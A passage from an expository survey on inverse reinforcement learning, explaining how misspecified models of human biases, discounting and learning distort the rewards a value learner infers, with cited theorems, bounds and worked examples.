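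This supports Steinhardt and Evans's argument that accurate predictions do not show that the inferred values are correct. In one of their examples, a person spends 99 boring days working toward a goal for day 100, and more varied data might still help. They therefore add a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior accurately in many different situations, so testing it in more of them would not expose the mistake.

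Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan's 2022 *Boltzmann policy distribution* falls between softmax noise and a learned planner. It applies the softmax idea to whole policies instead of single actions, so it can predict that a person who errs in one situation will err the same way again. This captures the regularity of a bias, which ordinary softmax misses, but it still doesn't distinguish a regular error from a regular preference.

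### How far a wrong model can mislead

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and a hopeful one. The discouraging result applies when actions can vary continuously, as with pressure on an accelerator. For any set of observations and any model of the driver, they can construct a driver who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

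The construction is contrived, because real biases seldom favour the exact actions the learner happened to observe. If the learner saw the driver press the pedal to exactly 41.37 per cent, the imagined driver has a special tendency to press it to that point, but is about as likely to press it to 41.36 or 41.38 per cent as the model predicts.

For better-behaved people, the error has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

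Here $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's choice probabilities $\tilde\pi$ are from the person's real ones $\pi^*$, and is zero when they match. The constant $c$ is larger when small changes in the reward change the person's behaviour more. Halving the model's average error halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

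Roughly, the limit requires that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising that reward further does not make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where this requirement fails, although it seems natural for someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla.

For short-sightedness, they show that $D_{KL}$ is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\delta)(1-\delta^*)}\;|\tilde\delta - \delta^*|,$$

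where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\tilde\delta$ and $\delta^*$ are the assumed and true discount factors. A similar formula covers false beliefs about what one's actions do. Both grow in proportion to the bias, but they can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a true factor of 0.9 and an assumed factor of 0.99, the formula gives 720. A model that thought all four actions equally likely, when the person always took the same one, would have a $D_{KL}$ of only 1.4.

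The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In grids and in the Lunar Lander game, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the bias. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real players, who tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the learner located the intended landing site more and more accurately. However, they could move the model straight towards the players' behaviour because they already had a program that imitated it, which a designer who adds one bias at a time doesn't have.

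Skalse and Abate study which mistakes in the model are harmless. According to their paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a softmax learner with unlimited data will learn a reward with the correct best policy if, in every situation, the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. The exact form of the errors doesn't matter. But if the learner must rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about α.

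Someone who takes salad nine days in ten and slips at random satisfies the condition. The office worker, who would on reflection prefer the salad but usually takes the doughnut, does not. The colleague who has doughnuts only on baking days satisfies it if the learner ignores when the canteen bakes, but not if the learner treats baking days as a separate situation, because the doughnut is the usual choice on those days. More detailed records can therefore make a softmax learner's conclusions worse.

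The theorems allow no mistake at all about the discount factor or about what people's actions lead to. Suppose a gain of 9 today is followed by a loss of 10 tomorrow. The two cancel for someone with a discount factor of 0.9, so that person behaves the same whether or not the reward function includes the pair. For someone with a discount factor of 0.99, the pair is worth −0.9, and a pair a thousand times larger is worth −900. A learner that sees only the first person's behaviour can't tell which of these pairs to include, but they may change what is best for a more patient person.

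These theorems describe what could go wrong for some reward function, and they treat every wrong answer as equally wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses a measure of distance instead, and its results are equally discouraging. Skalse and Abate also report that restricting the possible rewards, or building in a preference for some of them, would not change their results much. This is a concern for the agency-based treatment, which relies on a preference for simple utility functions, though none of the simulations here tests an agency-based learner.

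### People who are still learning

All the simulated people above keep the same policy, except for a few in the lander game whom Hong and colleagues observed partway through training. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who improve, such as a viewer who tries several genres before finding that they like thrillers. It proves what a value learner can infer under two assumptions about how people improve.

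The weaker assumption is that the person's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero. A learner can then do nearly as well as the person by assuming that their latest choice is their favourite. But it can't infer how much the person likes the other options. A viewer who watches only thrillers may find every other genre just as good or dislike them all, and loses nothing in either case.

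The stronger assumption is that the person chooses by softmax and that their estimates of what they like converge on the truth. The learner can then recover the whole reward function, up to a constant, by counting choices, because the early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the total. If the person learns at a typical rate, a hundred times as many choices cut the average error to roughly a tenth, though the learner needs far more data for options the person seldom picks.

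This fits Kosoy's view that some irrationality is an error that disappears with experience, but it doesn't help with errors that persist. For example, someone who has smoked for thirty years is not moving toward quitting, and a learner that counted their cigarettes would only become more confident that they value smoking. The results are purely theoretical, and the paper lists models of people with limited reasoning as future work.

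### An incomplete list of biases

Shah and colleagues think it is hopeless to know exactly which bias a person is displaying. Skalse and Abate expect every model of human behaviour to be wrong in some way, except perhaps in very narrow tasks. If they are right, designers who model biases explicitly can never list them all, and any error missing from the list may end up in the inferred preferences. Real people also combine biases, whereas most of the simulated people in the grid and car experiments had only one, with or without noise.

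The usual reply is that a list of biases can be useful without being complete. A softmax learner's list is also incomplete, since it models only random noise. Chan and colleagues found that modeling a roughly correct bias often works better than softmax, and Hong and colleagues found that inference improves as the model of the human becomes more accurate. These results support adding well-documented biases such as present bias, but they don't justify trusting the learner with an important decision. A learner that corrects for present bias may still misread the preferences of someone who has misjudged how long a task will take.

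Tasks with known goals can reveal biases that nobody has listed, because any gap between the goal and a person's behaviour must come from their planning. But this works only if people make the same errors when they pursue their own goals, and present bias, for example, varies with the type of reward.

A poor fit can also show a designer that something is missing. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, it would have revealed the extreme optimists, whose behaviour no reward function could explain, but not the extremely short-sighted people, whose behaviour the softmax model fitted almost perfectly.
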